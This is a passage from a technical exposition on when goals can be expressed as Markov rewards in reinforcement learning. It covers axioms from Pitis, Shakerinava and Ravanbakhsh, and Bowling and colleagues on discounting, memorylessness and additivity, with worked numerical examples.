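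The word "received" can also support restricting rewards to Markov ones, since a signal that arrives after a step is most naturally read as a response to that step. Abel and colleagues make the restriction for other reasons. They note that economists and biologists usually use reward to measure the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of a solar panel, and they doubt that an agent could learn well from a reward that depends on the whole history.

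### What "well thought of" requires

For Bowling and colleagues, a goal can be "well thought of" as reward if some reward and discount factor rank policies exactly as the goal does. Abel and colleagues apply a similar test to the value of each policy from the starting state. Neither test measures how easily an agent can learn from the reward.

Abel and colleagues cite a distinction that Jonathan Sorg drew in 2011 between rewards that define a task and rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" to guide an agent toward solving it. A reward of 1 for leaving a maze defines the task, but an agent that wanders at random may almost never receive it, so extra rewards for getting closer to the exit could help it learn. Abel and colleagues study only whether rewards can define tasks, so a reward that meets their criteria may still be useless for training.

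Abel and Ho note that much of the interest in rewards has come from their convenience for computation. Someone could therefore defend the hypothesis as good engineering advice even if no reward function exactly expresses some goals. That claim is more modest than Sutton's claim about "all of what we mean" by goals, and no theorem about preferences could settle it.

### How the rewards add up

"Cumulative sum" could mean an episodic total, a discounted total or, more loosely, an average, and the choice affects which goals a reward can express. Three policies can illustrate this. Rush makes three deliveries and then none, Steady makes a delivery on every tenth step, and Never always waits.

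Suppose the colleague ranks Rush first, Steady second and Never last. A discounted total with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each delivery gives this ranking. No average reward can express it, because Rush and Never both wait on all but a few steps and so always have the same average.

Now suppose the colleague cares only about the long-run rate of delivery, and so ranks Steady first and the other two equally. Average reward can express this ranking. With a constant positive discount factor, Rush and Never can tie only if a delivery and a wait earn the same reward, and then Steady ties with them too.

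Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive than ordinary Markov reward. The colleague's first ranking shows that this is not always true, since each can express a goal that the other cannot.

The discount factor is therefore part of what a reward means, and researchers disagree about where it should come from. Abel and colleagues treat it as a fixed feature of the environment, although they show that some tasks, including coffee on exactly one floor, cannot be expressed with any discount factor. Bowling and colleagues derive it from the preferences and let it vary between transitions.

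## 2017 to 2019: Discount factors that depend on state and action

Reinforcement-learning researchers first let the discount factor vary for practical reasons. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), White did so to separate the task from the environment. In her scheme, the environment determines which state follows each action. The task consists mainly of a reward and a discount factor for each transition, so one environment can have many tasks. The discount factor ranges from 0 to 1 and may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

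### Ending an episode with a discount factor of 0

White illustrates this with a chain of three states. The agent starts in the first state, can move left or right, and receives a reward of −1 per step. The episode ends when it moves right from the third state. Programmers usually represent the end by adding an artificial state in which the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. To run another episode, they have to put the agent back at the start.

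In White's version, the last step leads straight back to the first state and has a discount factor of 0, while every other step has a factor of 1. The zero removes all later rewards from the return. An agent that always moves right therefore has a return of −3 from the first state, even though the process never stops.

This works only if the discount factor depends on the whole transition, not just the state the agent enters. Suppose entering the first state always carried a factor of 0. Moving left from the second state would then count as one step, although finishing that way takes four, one back and three forward. Moving right and finishing takes two steps, so the agent would go left and never reach the end.

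A small positive discount factor gives a partial ending. White tested one on a simulated taxi that loses a point for most steps and a little more for each turn, with the turn penalty doubling once the passenger is aboard. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimized turn penalties on the way to the passenger, but then had to make heavily penalized turns, for a total of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it arrived facing a better direction and scored −7.7. In theory, a constant factor close to 1 should lead to the same route, but White found that numerical imprecision produced a worse one.

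Bowling and colleagues later built White's discount factors into their definition of cumulative reward. In 2019, Pitis argued from axioms that rational preferences have this form, which the convenience of White's discount factors does not show.

### Ranking states and policies together

Pitis ranks what he calls prospects. A prospect (s, Π) consists of the agent's starting state s and the policy Π that it follows from then on. The policy may act differently at different times.

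He doesn't rank trajectories, which are endless in his framework, because a trajectory leaves out what could have happened. Suppose the office robot takes a shortcut across a wet floor and arrives without slipping. Taking the shortcut may still have been a bad choice. To judge it, one would have to know what the robot would have done after a fall, and the trajectory doesn't include that.

Ranking policies without a starting state doesn't work either. One policy may be better than another in one building but worse in a second building that the robot can't reach from the first. A prospect avoids both problems. It leaves all the uncertainty unresolved, as the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus do.

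The ranking of prospects must not depend on the date or on anything that happened before the agent reached s. The colleague's dislike of a second cup violates this assumption unless the state records earlier deliveries.

Prospects are also hard to compare in practice. A robot in the kitchen can choose between two policies, but it never chooses between starting in the kitchen with one policy and starting in the hall with another. Pitis borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and imagines someone choosing between prospects from outside all of them. He argues that an agent's designer, who can set the agent's internal state, is in a somewhat similar position. But he admits there is no obvious way to collect such preferences from people.

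Most later work ranks histories instead. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the two approaches are connected, because the rewards and discount factors derived from a ranking of prospects can be used to score individual trajectories.

### The seven axioms

Pitis's first four axioms are the vNM axioms, applied to lotteries over prospects and written in terms of strict preference. Asymmetry and negative transitivity replace completeness and transitivity. Asymmetry means that if p is better than q, then q is not better than p. Negative transitivity means that if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r. The other two are the usual independence and continuity axioms. The last three axioms concern time.

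*Irrelevance of unrealizable actions* means that two policies are equally good from a state if they produce the same behaviour from there, so it doesn't matter what a policy would do in states the agent can never reach.

*Dynamic consistency* is familiar from Pitis's proof of Sobel's result. To state it exactly, let aΠ be the plan of taking action a and then following Π, and let T(s, a) be the lottery over the next state. The axiom is

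(T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω) exactly when (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ),

where ≻ means "is better than". The first comparison comes after the agent has acted but before it learns which state it has reached. Π may therefore be better overall and still be worse in some of the possible next states.

*Horizon continuity*, also from that proof, means that as n grows, the value of following Π for n steps and then any other policy approaches the value of following Π forever.

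From all the axioms except the last, Pitis derives the relation

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and Γ(s, a) is positive. The proof uses the same step as Meyer's and Epstein's, in which two vNM utility functions for one ranking differ only in zero and unit. R is a Markov reward, and Γ is a discount factor that may differ for each state and action.

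Pitis presents this as justifying a slight generalization of White's approach, but his axioms exclude some of the discount factors she uses. If the last step of an episode has a discount factor of 0, the agent is indifferent before that step to everything that happens afterward, but has preferences about what happens next once the step is over. This violates dynamic consistency. Pitis instead ends episodes with the artificial final state that White wanted to remove.

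A discount factor that depends on which state the agent lands in can also violate the axiom. Suppose an action leads to state x or y with equal probability, with a factor of 1 for x and 0.5 for y. Before the step, an improvement of 2 in x is worth more than an improvement of 3 in y, but after the step, before the agent knows which state it is in, the improvement in y is worth more.

### The Cliff Example

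The usual fixed-discount objective satisfies all seven axioms, but some preferences that satisfy them can't be expressed with a fixed discount factor. Pitis shows this with an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff. The axioms therefore don't justify the usual practice of choosing one discount factor for everything.

An agent moves along three parallel paths and can jump down one level per step but can never climb back up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. Jumping immediately from the middle path to the low path is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, two immediate jumps to the low path are worth 70, and waiting one step before jumping is worth 60.

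These values determine the rewards under a fixed discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and a step along the high path a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards have discounted sums of −20 and −30, so the fixed discount makes the middle path better than the high one, although the high path is actually worth 50 more.

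The table compares the utilities that follow from Pitis's own rewards and discount factors with those from a fixed discount.

| Steps along the path before going down | Middle path | High path | Middle path, γ = 0.9 | High path, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 61.25 | 55 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 51.25 | 45.6 | 35.6 |
| Never goes down | 0 | 50 | −20 | −30 |

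The error comes from how much each step of delay lowers utility. On both paths, the first step lowers it by 10. Under a fixed discount of 0.9, the next step lowers it by 9 and the one after that by 8.1, so waiting forever lowers it by 100 on either path. In the true utilities, each further loss on the high path is half the one before, so waiting forever lowers utility by only 20. On the middle path, each further loss is 0.875 times the one before, so waiting forever lowers utility by 80.

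A different fixed discount factor below 1 would not help. The first delay lowers the value of both paths by the same amount, so with a shared discount factor every later delay does too. The middle path therefore always keeps its initial lead of 10.

Changing the scale of utility wouldn't help either, because the factors 0.5 and 0.875 are ratios of utility differences, and the preferences fix those ratios. With these two factors, a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a step along the middle path has a reward of 0. Pitis uses a factor of 0.9 for the remaining steps, with rewards of 10 for a step along the low path, −10 for jumping to that path and −2 for jumping from high to middle. Other choices would fit the stated utilities equally well.

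The reversal matters because it also affects choices from a single state, even though an agent never has to choose between starting on the high path and starting on the middle one. For an agent on the high path, staying there forever is worth 50, while jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2. With the fixed discount, these values become −30 and −20, so the worse plan ranks higher.

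Pitis chose these numbers to illustrate a point, not to measure anyone's preferences. They could describe someone who would find it tolerable to stay on the high path forever, so that putting off the descent soon stops mattering. The example shows that such a person can satisfy every axiom and still have no fixed discount factor.

### Why a discount factor may exceed 1

The relation requires Γ to be positive but sets no upper limit for a single step. Besides his chess objection to Meyer and Epstein's limit of 1, Pitis argues that only prospects need a utility in his framework, so the total along one trajectory may be infinite if that trajectory has probability zero.

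He illustrates this by changing the high path. Each time the agent tries to stay on it, there is now a 50% chance that it trips and slides down to the middle path. A step along the high path still has a reward of 25, but its discount factor is 1.2. Suppose the agent keeps trying to stay high and, if it trips, jumps to the low path, which is worth 80 from there. The value X of this plan satisfies

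X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × X + 0.5 × 80),

so X = 182.5. If the agent never tripped, the weights 1, 1.2, 1.44, … would add up to an infinite total. But the chance of staying up halves with every step, so the expected weight shrinks by a factor of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. After ten steps, the weight is about 6.2, but the chance of still being on the high path is 1 in 1,024.

Horizon continuity rules out factors that are too large. If the agent tripped only one time in ten, the expected weight would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per step. The corresponding equation still has a solution, X = −432.5, but it is meaningless because every extra step on the high path raises the value of the plan and moves it further from −432.5. Pitis proves that, for finitely many states and a sufficiently varied set of prospects, the axiom forces the expected weight of the distant future to shrink to zero under every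 stationary policy.

A discount factor of 1.2 is therefore acceptable in one environment but not in another, depending on how often the agent trips. This fits poorly with defining goals independently of the environment, as Bowling and colleagues do. They keep every discount factor between 0 and 1.

Discount factors above 1 are less unusual in economics, where a negative real interest rate makes a payment next year worth more than the same payment today. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, cite a model of government spending in which a shock raises the discount factor to 1.02. They replace the usual requirement that the factor be below 1 with a weaker one called eventual discounting. The expected product of the discount factors must be below 1 after some number of steps, from every starting state. A best policy then exists, and the standard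 planning algorithms find it.

Their theorem covers only discount factors that the agent cannot influence, such as those driven by interest rates. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) extends the result to factors that depend on the state, the action and the next state, provided that expected weights shrink in the long run under every stationary policy. The tripping agent meets this condition. One of the book's economic models barely meets it, with a factor that ranges from 0.95 to 1.04 and expected weights that shrink by only 0.04% per step in the long run.

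These results assume that the environment is known. For an agent that has to learn by trial and error, *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) proves that a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, converges even if some discount factors exceed 1. But the proof requires the sum of the weights to be bounded along every trajectory, however unlikely. This excludes the tripping agent and, if the factors don't change over time, any factor of 1 or more. Even when no factor exceeds 1, ordinary Q-learning can converge to the wrong values. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) describes such a case, in which the factor is 1 in all states but one.

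### A fixed discount that preserves the best policy

A fixed discount can still lead an agent to the best policy, even if it cannot express the whole ranking. Let U*(s) be the utility of following a best policy from state s, and let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a first and then following that policy. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the reward

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)].

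He calls the resulting decision process the optimizing MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process. Moving the last term to the other side shows that the reward for an action plus γ times the best utility afterwards equals U*(s, a), the true utility of taking that action and then acting optimally. The best action in each state and its value are therefore unchanged. No other reward function with the same γ reproduces all the values U*(s, a).

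In the Cliff Example, this formula gives the rewards of −2 and −3 above. With these rewards, the agent correctly goes down to the low path immediately, and they misrank only suboptimal plans.

If a goal means a single best policy, the optimizing MDP can express it with a fixed discount in any given environment. But the formula requires U*, so a designer has to solve the problem before writing down the reward. With γ = 0, the reward for each action is the utility of taking it and then acting optimally. Bowling and colleagues' objection to rewarding the right chess moves also applies here, because little is left for the agent to work out.

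The misranking matters most when the environment changes. Suppose a fence goes up between the middle and low paths after the designer has calculated the rewards. An agent on the high path can now stay there, for a true utility of 50, or jump to the middle path and stay there, for −2. An agent that maximizes the old rewards with γ = 0.9 would jump immediately, while one with Pitis's rewards and variable discount factors would stay on the high path.

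The same problem can arise when someone infers a reward from observed behaviour. Pitis's theorem guarantees that some fixed-discount reward explains any optimal behaviour consistent with his axioms, but that reward may not predict what the same agent would do if its best option were unavailable. He therefore suggests inferring the reward and the discount factors together.

Misranking also matters for an agent that never finds the best policy, and Pitis thinks this may be true of every intelligent agent if the preferences are complex enough. He derives a formula for the error. For a plan that repeats one step forever in the same state, it reduces to

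true utility = value in the optimizing MDP + (γ − Γ)/(1 − Γ) × shortfall,

where the shortfall is how far that value lies below the best one. Staying forever on either the high or the middle path has a shortfall of 100. The correction is 0.4/0.5 × 100 = 80 for the high path and 0.025/0.125 × 100 = 20 for the middle path, which gives the true utilities of 50 and 0.

The error disappears if the plan is optimal or if γ equals Γ, and it stays small if the plan is nearly optimal. But reducing the shortfall doesn't always improve the true utility. From the high path, jumping to the middle path and staying there has a shortfall of 90, compared with 100 for staying high, but it loses 72 in true utility, while staying high loses only 20. An agent that improves gradually according to the optimizing MDP may therefore pass through plans with lower true utility before it reaches a better one.

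Pitis suggests two remedies. The first is to give the agent the variable discount factors along with the rewards. This requires very precise numbers. For example, raising a constant discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of receiving 1 at every step forever from 100 to about 111. The second is to have the agent first choose among broad goals, whose relative value may be easier to state correctly, and then pursue the chosen goal using a separate reward with a fixed discount factor.

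Most deep reinforcement learning still uses one fixed discount factor, according to *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Their method learns a different factor for each state, between 0.900 and 0.999, but they treat discounting as a way to make value estimates less noisy when the real aim is a long-run or undiscounted total. A factor that varies in their algorithm therefore doesn't imply that the goal itself discounts some steps more than others.

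## 2022: Memorylessness, additivity and the structure each gives to reward

In 2022 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh studied preferences over lotteries on finite trajectories instead of Pitis's prospects. They added conditions to the vNM axioms, and each added condition simplifies the utility function. In the table, t·τ is the transition t followed by the trajectory τ.

| Strongest condition added | Utility of a trajectory | Numbers to specify |
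|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | One per trajectory |
| Memorylessness | u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 | Two per transition |
| Additivity | The sum of r(t) over its transitions | One per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end state) − φ(start state) | One per state |

Their environment is a Markov decision process without the reward. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, so each transition in a trajectory must start where the previous one ended. Each state s also has an empty trajectory ε_s, in which the agent is in s and nothing happens. The environment determines which trajectories are possible, but the probabilities of those trajectories do not affect the preferences.

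### Memorylessness gives a reward and a multiplier

*Memorylessness* means that for every trajectory τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

Adding the same past before two lotteries never changes which one the agent prefers. In the small world with two routes to a junction and two exits, the agent must therefore prefer the same exit whichever route it took.

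Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. The colleague's dislike of a second cup is a counterexample. The kitchen's single state is enough to predict what the robot's actions will do, but not to compare the possible futures, because the colleague's preference depends on whether they have already had a cup.

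The utility formula follows from the affine step that Meyer and Epstein used, with memorylessness in place of stationarity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an environment with the functions r and m an affine-reward Markov decision process. The preferences determine r up to the choice of unit and m completely, except after transitions where every possible continuation is exactly as good as no continuation. Any multiplier works there.

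Four numbers, a reward and a multiplier for each of the coffee robot's two transitions, would replace the million or so utilities of its 20-step histories. Surprisingly, memorylessness still allows a preference between two routes to reverse when the same exit follows both. Suppose the first route has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, the second has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and the exit is worth 4. The first route is better on its own, but with the exit added it is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, while the second is worth 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

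Because m(t) must be positive, the axiom also excludes events after which nothing matters, such as the robot's destruction. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) revises the axiom to allow such events. In the revised version, each event either preserves the ranking of continuations or makes them all equally good. Events of the second kind have a multiplier of 0, like the last step of an episode in White's scheme.

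### A risk-averse goal with a Markov reward

Suppose the utility of a trajectory is 1 − 2^(−G), where G is the total amount of money gained. Each further unit of money adds half as much utility as the one before. An even chance of gaining or losing one unit has an expected utility of (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25, and declining the bet has a utility of 0, so someone with this utility function declines.

Putting a gain of 1 in front of a trajectory with total G gives

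1 − 2^(−(1 + G)) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−G)),

so a gain of 1 has a reward of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5. Putting a loss of 1 in front gives

1 − 2^(−(G − 1)) = −1 + 2 × (1 − 2^(−G)),

so a loss of 1 has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 2. A gain followed by a loss is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and a loss followed by a gain is worth −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, as they should be.

These preferences are memoryless because past winnings multiply all later utilities by the same factor and so never affect which bets the person accepts. Someone who gambles more freely after winning violates the axiom, unless the state records the winnings.

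This form of risk aversion therefore has a Markov reward if the multiplier can vary. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward ranks policies by the expected value of an exponential function of the discounted total, or of any other standard risk-averse function of it. Their result does not apply to the example, because its multiplier varies and its total is undiscounted. The example also needs a multiplier above 1, which Bowling and colleagues do not allow.

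Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, use the same utility function to turn added rewards into multiplied ones. 2^(−G) is a product with one factor per step, and maximizing expected utility means minimizing this product's expected value. Their printed formula mistakenly multiplies the utilities themselves, which would give two gains of 2 a utility of 0.44 instead of 0.94.

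### Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1

*Additivity* applies to any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in a state s, lotteries L and M that start from s, other lotteries N and K, and probability p. It requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

Suppose two gambles are decided by the same coin, and on heads both begin with the same past, τ₁. Replacing τ₁ with τ₂ in both gambles must not change which is better, even if their outcomes on tails differ. If their outcomes on tails are the same and τ₂ is empty, the condition reduces to memorylessness.

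The proof that m(t) = 1 takes only a few lines. Let t lead to the state s′, and let τ be a continuation from s′ whose utility is not zero. Write ε for the empty trajectory in s′. Any lottery is as good as itself, so

½τ + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½τ.

Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first term on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

The empty trajectory has utility 0 and t alone has utility r(t), so doubling the expected utilities gives

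r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

Since u(τ) is not zero, m(t) = 1. If every continuation has utility 0, the multiplier makes no difference and can be set to 1.

The money example fails at the second step. If t and τ are both gains of 1, the left side is an even chance of 2 or nothing, with an expected utility of 0.375. The right side is a certain gain of 1, with a utility of 0.5.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that additivity is hard to interpret. They suggest checking a condition that additivity implies: if some parts of a trajectory are fixed, the agent can ignore them and optimize each remaining part separately. They warn that this condition does not guarantee additivity. In the money example, more money in one part of a trajectory is better whatever happens in the others, but the preferences are not additive.

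In the world with two routes, additivity rules out the surprising preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the axiom with a similar case, where a better first part followed by a better last part must make a better whole.

### Path-obliviousness leaves only the start and the end

*Path-obliviousness* means that τ₁ ~ τ₂ whenever τ₁ and τ₂ have the same start state and the same end state. Any loop is therefore exactly as good as doing nothing.

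Together with additivity, this makes a trajectory's utility the difference between the values of a function φ at its last and first states. If the agent can reach every other state from some reference state, we can define φ(s) as the utility of any trajectory from the reference state to s. A trajectory from the reference state to a state a and then to a state b has utility φ(b). By additivity, this equals φ(a) plus the utility of the part from a to b, so that part has utility φ(b) − φ(a).

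This suits an agent that only has to reach some final state. If all that matters is whether a cup is on the colleague's desk, φ can be 1 when it is and 0 when it isn't. Wasted time and spilled coffee don't affect the reward unless they are part of the state. An action penalty of −1 per step violates the condition because it makes the total reward around a loop negative.

The reward φ(next state) − φ(present state) has the same form as the term that Ng and his colleagues add to a reward without changing the best behaviour. Without discounting, their term is harmless only if all the trajectories being compared end at the same value of φ, but here the goal depends entirely on the final value of φ.

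Path-oblivious preferences are also compatible with many attitudes to risk. If the state records a person's wealth and φ is the logarithm of that wealth, the reward for each step is the change in the logarithm. Someone with 8 units is then indifferent between accepting and refusing a bet that is equally likely to halve or double their wealth. This person is risk-averse about money even though the rewards add up.

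### Why the best policy needs no memory

Suppose an agent has reached state s by a trajectory τ. Under memorylessness, its total utility will be

u(τ) + m(τ) × (utility of what follows),

where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. The agent can no longer change u(τ) or m(τ), and m(τ) is positive, so it should maximize the expected utility of what follows. In a Markov decision process, this depends only on s and the agent's later choices.

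For example, let the person with exponential utility choose between 1 for certain and an even chance of 3 or nothing.

| Past | u(τ) | m(τ) | Total utility with the certain 1 | Total utility with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Gained 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Lost 3 | −7 | 8 | −3 | −3.5 |

The certain 1 is better in every row.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its initial segments as they grow longer. They assume that every policy has a well-defined expected utility from every state. They then build a memoryless policy by taking, in each state, the first action of a policy that is optimal from that state.

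This construction can fail. Suppose the robot has to deliver a single cup, with a reward of 1 whenever it does so and no discounting. Waiting once and then delivering is optimal, but a policy that always repeats the first action waits forever and earns nothing. Delivering at once is also optimal and needs no memory, so the conclusion holds here, but the proof does not establish it. Pitis avoids the problem by assuming horizon continuity, which these preferences violate.

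The assumption that expected utilities exist can also fail. Suppose each step costs 1, and after each step the process stops with probability 1/2. The expected loss is 2. But a loss of exactly k has probability 1/2ᵏ and utility 1 − 2ᵏ, so it adds 1/2ᵏ − 1 to the expected utility. These terms approach −1 as k grows, so their sum is −∞. Baier and colleagues give a similar example for expected products. They show that if the maximum expected product is finite, some policy without memory achieves it, but if it is infinite, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. The problem does not arise when money can only be gained. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) notes that the values are then finite for a risk-averse exponential utility, and that a deterministic policy without memory is optimal.

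Even when limits exist, the result can depend on whether the limit or the average is taken first. Baier and colleagues describe a plant population that is equally likely to grow by 30% or shrink by 25% each year. Its expected size grows by 2.5% a year, but a good year and a bad year together multiply it by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, so it almost certainly dies out in the long run. If utility is the proportional change in population, preferences are memoryless, with multipliers of 1.3 and 0.75. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the limit along each trajectory before averaging, which ranks the plants below a population that never changes. Bowling and colleagues compare expected totals after n years, which would rank the plants above the unchanging population if multipliers above 1 were allowed.

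### Discounting as a chance of termination

Additivity seems to rule out discounting, since it requires every multiplier to be 1. But an agent with additive preferences will still act as if it discounts when the process might stop. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's framework, each transition has a probability of ending the interaction. To reproduce a discount factor γ, they replace this probability T with

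1 − γ(1 − T).

With γ = 0.9, a 20% chance of stopping becomes 28%. If T was 0, the agent now receives the reward on step k with probability γᵏ⁻¹, so the expected sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces this interpretation to the original model of the 1950s.

This moves impatience from the goal to the environment. An additive goal with a reward of 1 per delivery ranks dw and wd equally, but the robot should still deliver first because it may not get a second step. A multiplier that varies between transitions can also be interpreted as a probability of continuing, as long as it never exceeds 1, which rules out the multiplier of 2 for a loss.

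The two interpretations of γ are interchangeable only when the agent maximizes an expected sum. The table shows the expected utility of the same two options when the utility function is 1 − 2^(−G) and γ = 0.5.

| Option | Paid now | Paid one step later, amounts halved | Paid one step later, with a 50% chance of stopping first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Even chance of 3 or nothing | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

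A chance of stopping halves both utilities, so the choice doesn't change. Discounting the money makes the stakes smaller, and because this person is less averse to small risks, the preference reverses. An exponential function of discounted money therefore violates memorylessness.

The best policy may then have to change over time, as *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in reviewing a 1987 analysis by Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel, but it still doesn't have to depend on past gains or losses. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) finds the same for costs in continuous time, so the agent needs to track elapsed time but not its past costs.

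### Comparisons between different starting states

The proof that m(t) = 1 uses a gamble in which a coin flip decides which of two states the trajectory starts in. No agent ever faces such a choice, as with the prospects that Pitis ranked. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh still need these comparisons because their completeness axiom covers all lotteries over trajectories, wherever the trajectories start.

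They also set the utility of every empty trajectory to 0. The vNM theorem lets them choose the zero point only once, not separately for each state, so this adds the assumption that being in one state with nothing more to come is exactly as good as being in any other.

This assumption does little harm. Suppose ending up in the stairwell, where people may trip over the robot, has 2 less utility than ending up in the kitchen. With additive preferences, the designer can subtract 2 from the reward for entering the stairwell and add 2 to the reward for leaving it. All trajectories from the same starting state then rank correctly. More generally, if z(s) is the utility of the empty trajectory in s, the designer adds m(t)z(next state) − z(present state) to each reward.

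Comparing utility differences across starting states has larger consequences. Suppose the state records the person's wealth, and G is the gain since the start. The multipliers are still 0.5 for a gain of 1 and 2 for a loss of 1, so the preferences are not additive. Now multiply the utility of every trajectory that starts with wealth x by 2^(−x). This doesn't change any of the person's choices, because the trajectories available in any one choice all start with the same wealth. But a step from wealth x to wealth y now has a reward of 2^(−x) − 2^(−y) and a multiplier of 1, so the rewards add up.

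The two versions differ only in how they compare gains from different starting points. Gaining 1 from a wealth of 0 is worth 0.5 in both, but gaining 2 from a wealth of 3 is worth 0.75 in the original version and about 0.09 in the rescaled one. Whether these preferences count as additive therefore depends on comparisons that the person never has to make. The scale does matter to a designer whose agent must use one policy from many starting states and cannot do its best from all of them, because the scale determines which starts count for more.

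Rescaling cannot remove every multiplier. If a trajectory returns to the state where it started, the scale is the same at the start and end, so rescaling does not change the product of the multipliers around the loop. In the Cliff Example, each step along a path returns to the same state, so the factors 0.5 and 0.875 remain.

Bowling and colleagues avoid starting states. Their framework has one empty history, and any transition can follow any other or itself. The ranking must therefore cover sequences that no environment may produce, such as a robot making a delivery on the first floor and another on the thirtieth one step later.

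## 2022 to 2026: Five axioms that characterize Markov reward

In December 2022, Bowling and colleagues sought the exact conditions under which Sutton's sentence is true. They gave each phrase a mathematical meaning and added one axiom about time to the four vNM axioms.

### Four assumptions about Sutton's sentence

| Assumption | Part of the sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "goals and purposes" | A preference relation over lotteries on finite histories |
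| 2 | None, but needed to get from histories to policies | One policy is at least as good as another if its n-step lottery is at least as good for every n from some point on |
| 3 | "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" | One policy is at least as good as another if its expected n-step total is at least as large for every n from some point on |
| 4 | "well thought of" | Some reward and discount function rank policies exactly as the goal does |

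A transition here is an observation and an action. In a given environment, a policy produces one lottery for each length n, over the histories of that length. The probability of a history is the product of the environment's probability for each observation and the policy's probability for each action.

The total in Assumption 3 uses White's transition-dependent discount factors:

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + ⋯,

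where every γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. If every factor is 1, this is a plain sum. A constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted total, and a factor of 0 on some transitions divides experience into episodes.

Assumption 2 lets the preference between two policies switch back and forth for a long time, provided it eventually settles. Abel and Ho call this a natural view but "just one choice", and Abel is an author of both papers. Bowling and colleagues mention horizon continuity and countable transitivity as other ways to handle endless experience.

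Taken literally, Assumption 4 applies to every preference relation, which makes the hypothesis false because Assumption 1 allows cyclical relations. The useful question is which preference relations have a suitable reward and discount function.

### Deriving the fifth axiom

A Markov reward requires preferences to have a certain structure over time. To state this structure without mentioning utility, Bowling and colleagues used the fact that choices between lotteries can reveal how much better one thing is than another.

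Suppose we want to say that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, for some positive number α. In terms of utility, this means

u(A) − u(B) = α × [u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α turns the weights on each side into probabilities, so the equation says that two lotteries are equally good:

pA + (1 − p)D ~ pB + (1 − p)C, where p = 1/(1 + α).

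For example, with α = 1, an apple is better than a banana by as much as tea is better than water if a coin toss between an apple and water is exactly as good as a coin toss between a banana and tea.

The fifth axiom applies this to time. *Temporal γ-indifference* means that for every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

The difference in utility between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the difference between A and B. The factor may differ between transitions, but for a given transition it must be the same for all A and B.

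Suppose the office robot's colleague values every cup of coffee equally, except that each wait multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.8. Let t be a wait, A a delivery and B the empty history. The probabilities are then 1/1.8 = 5/9 and 0.8/1.8 = 4/9. A wait with nothing after it is worth nothing, so the axiom requires a 5/9 chance of a cup after one wait to be as good as a 4/9 chance of an immediate cup. This holds because 5/9 × 0.8 = 4/9.

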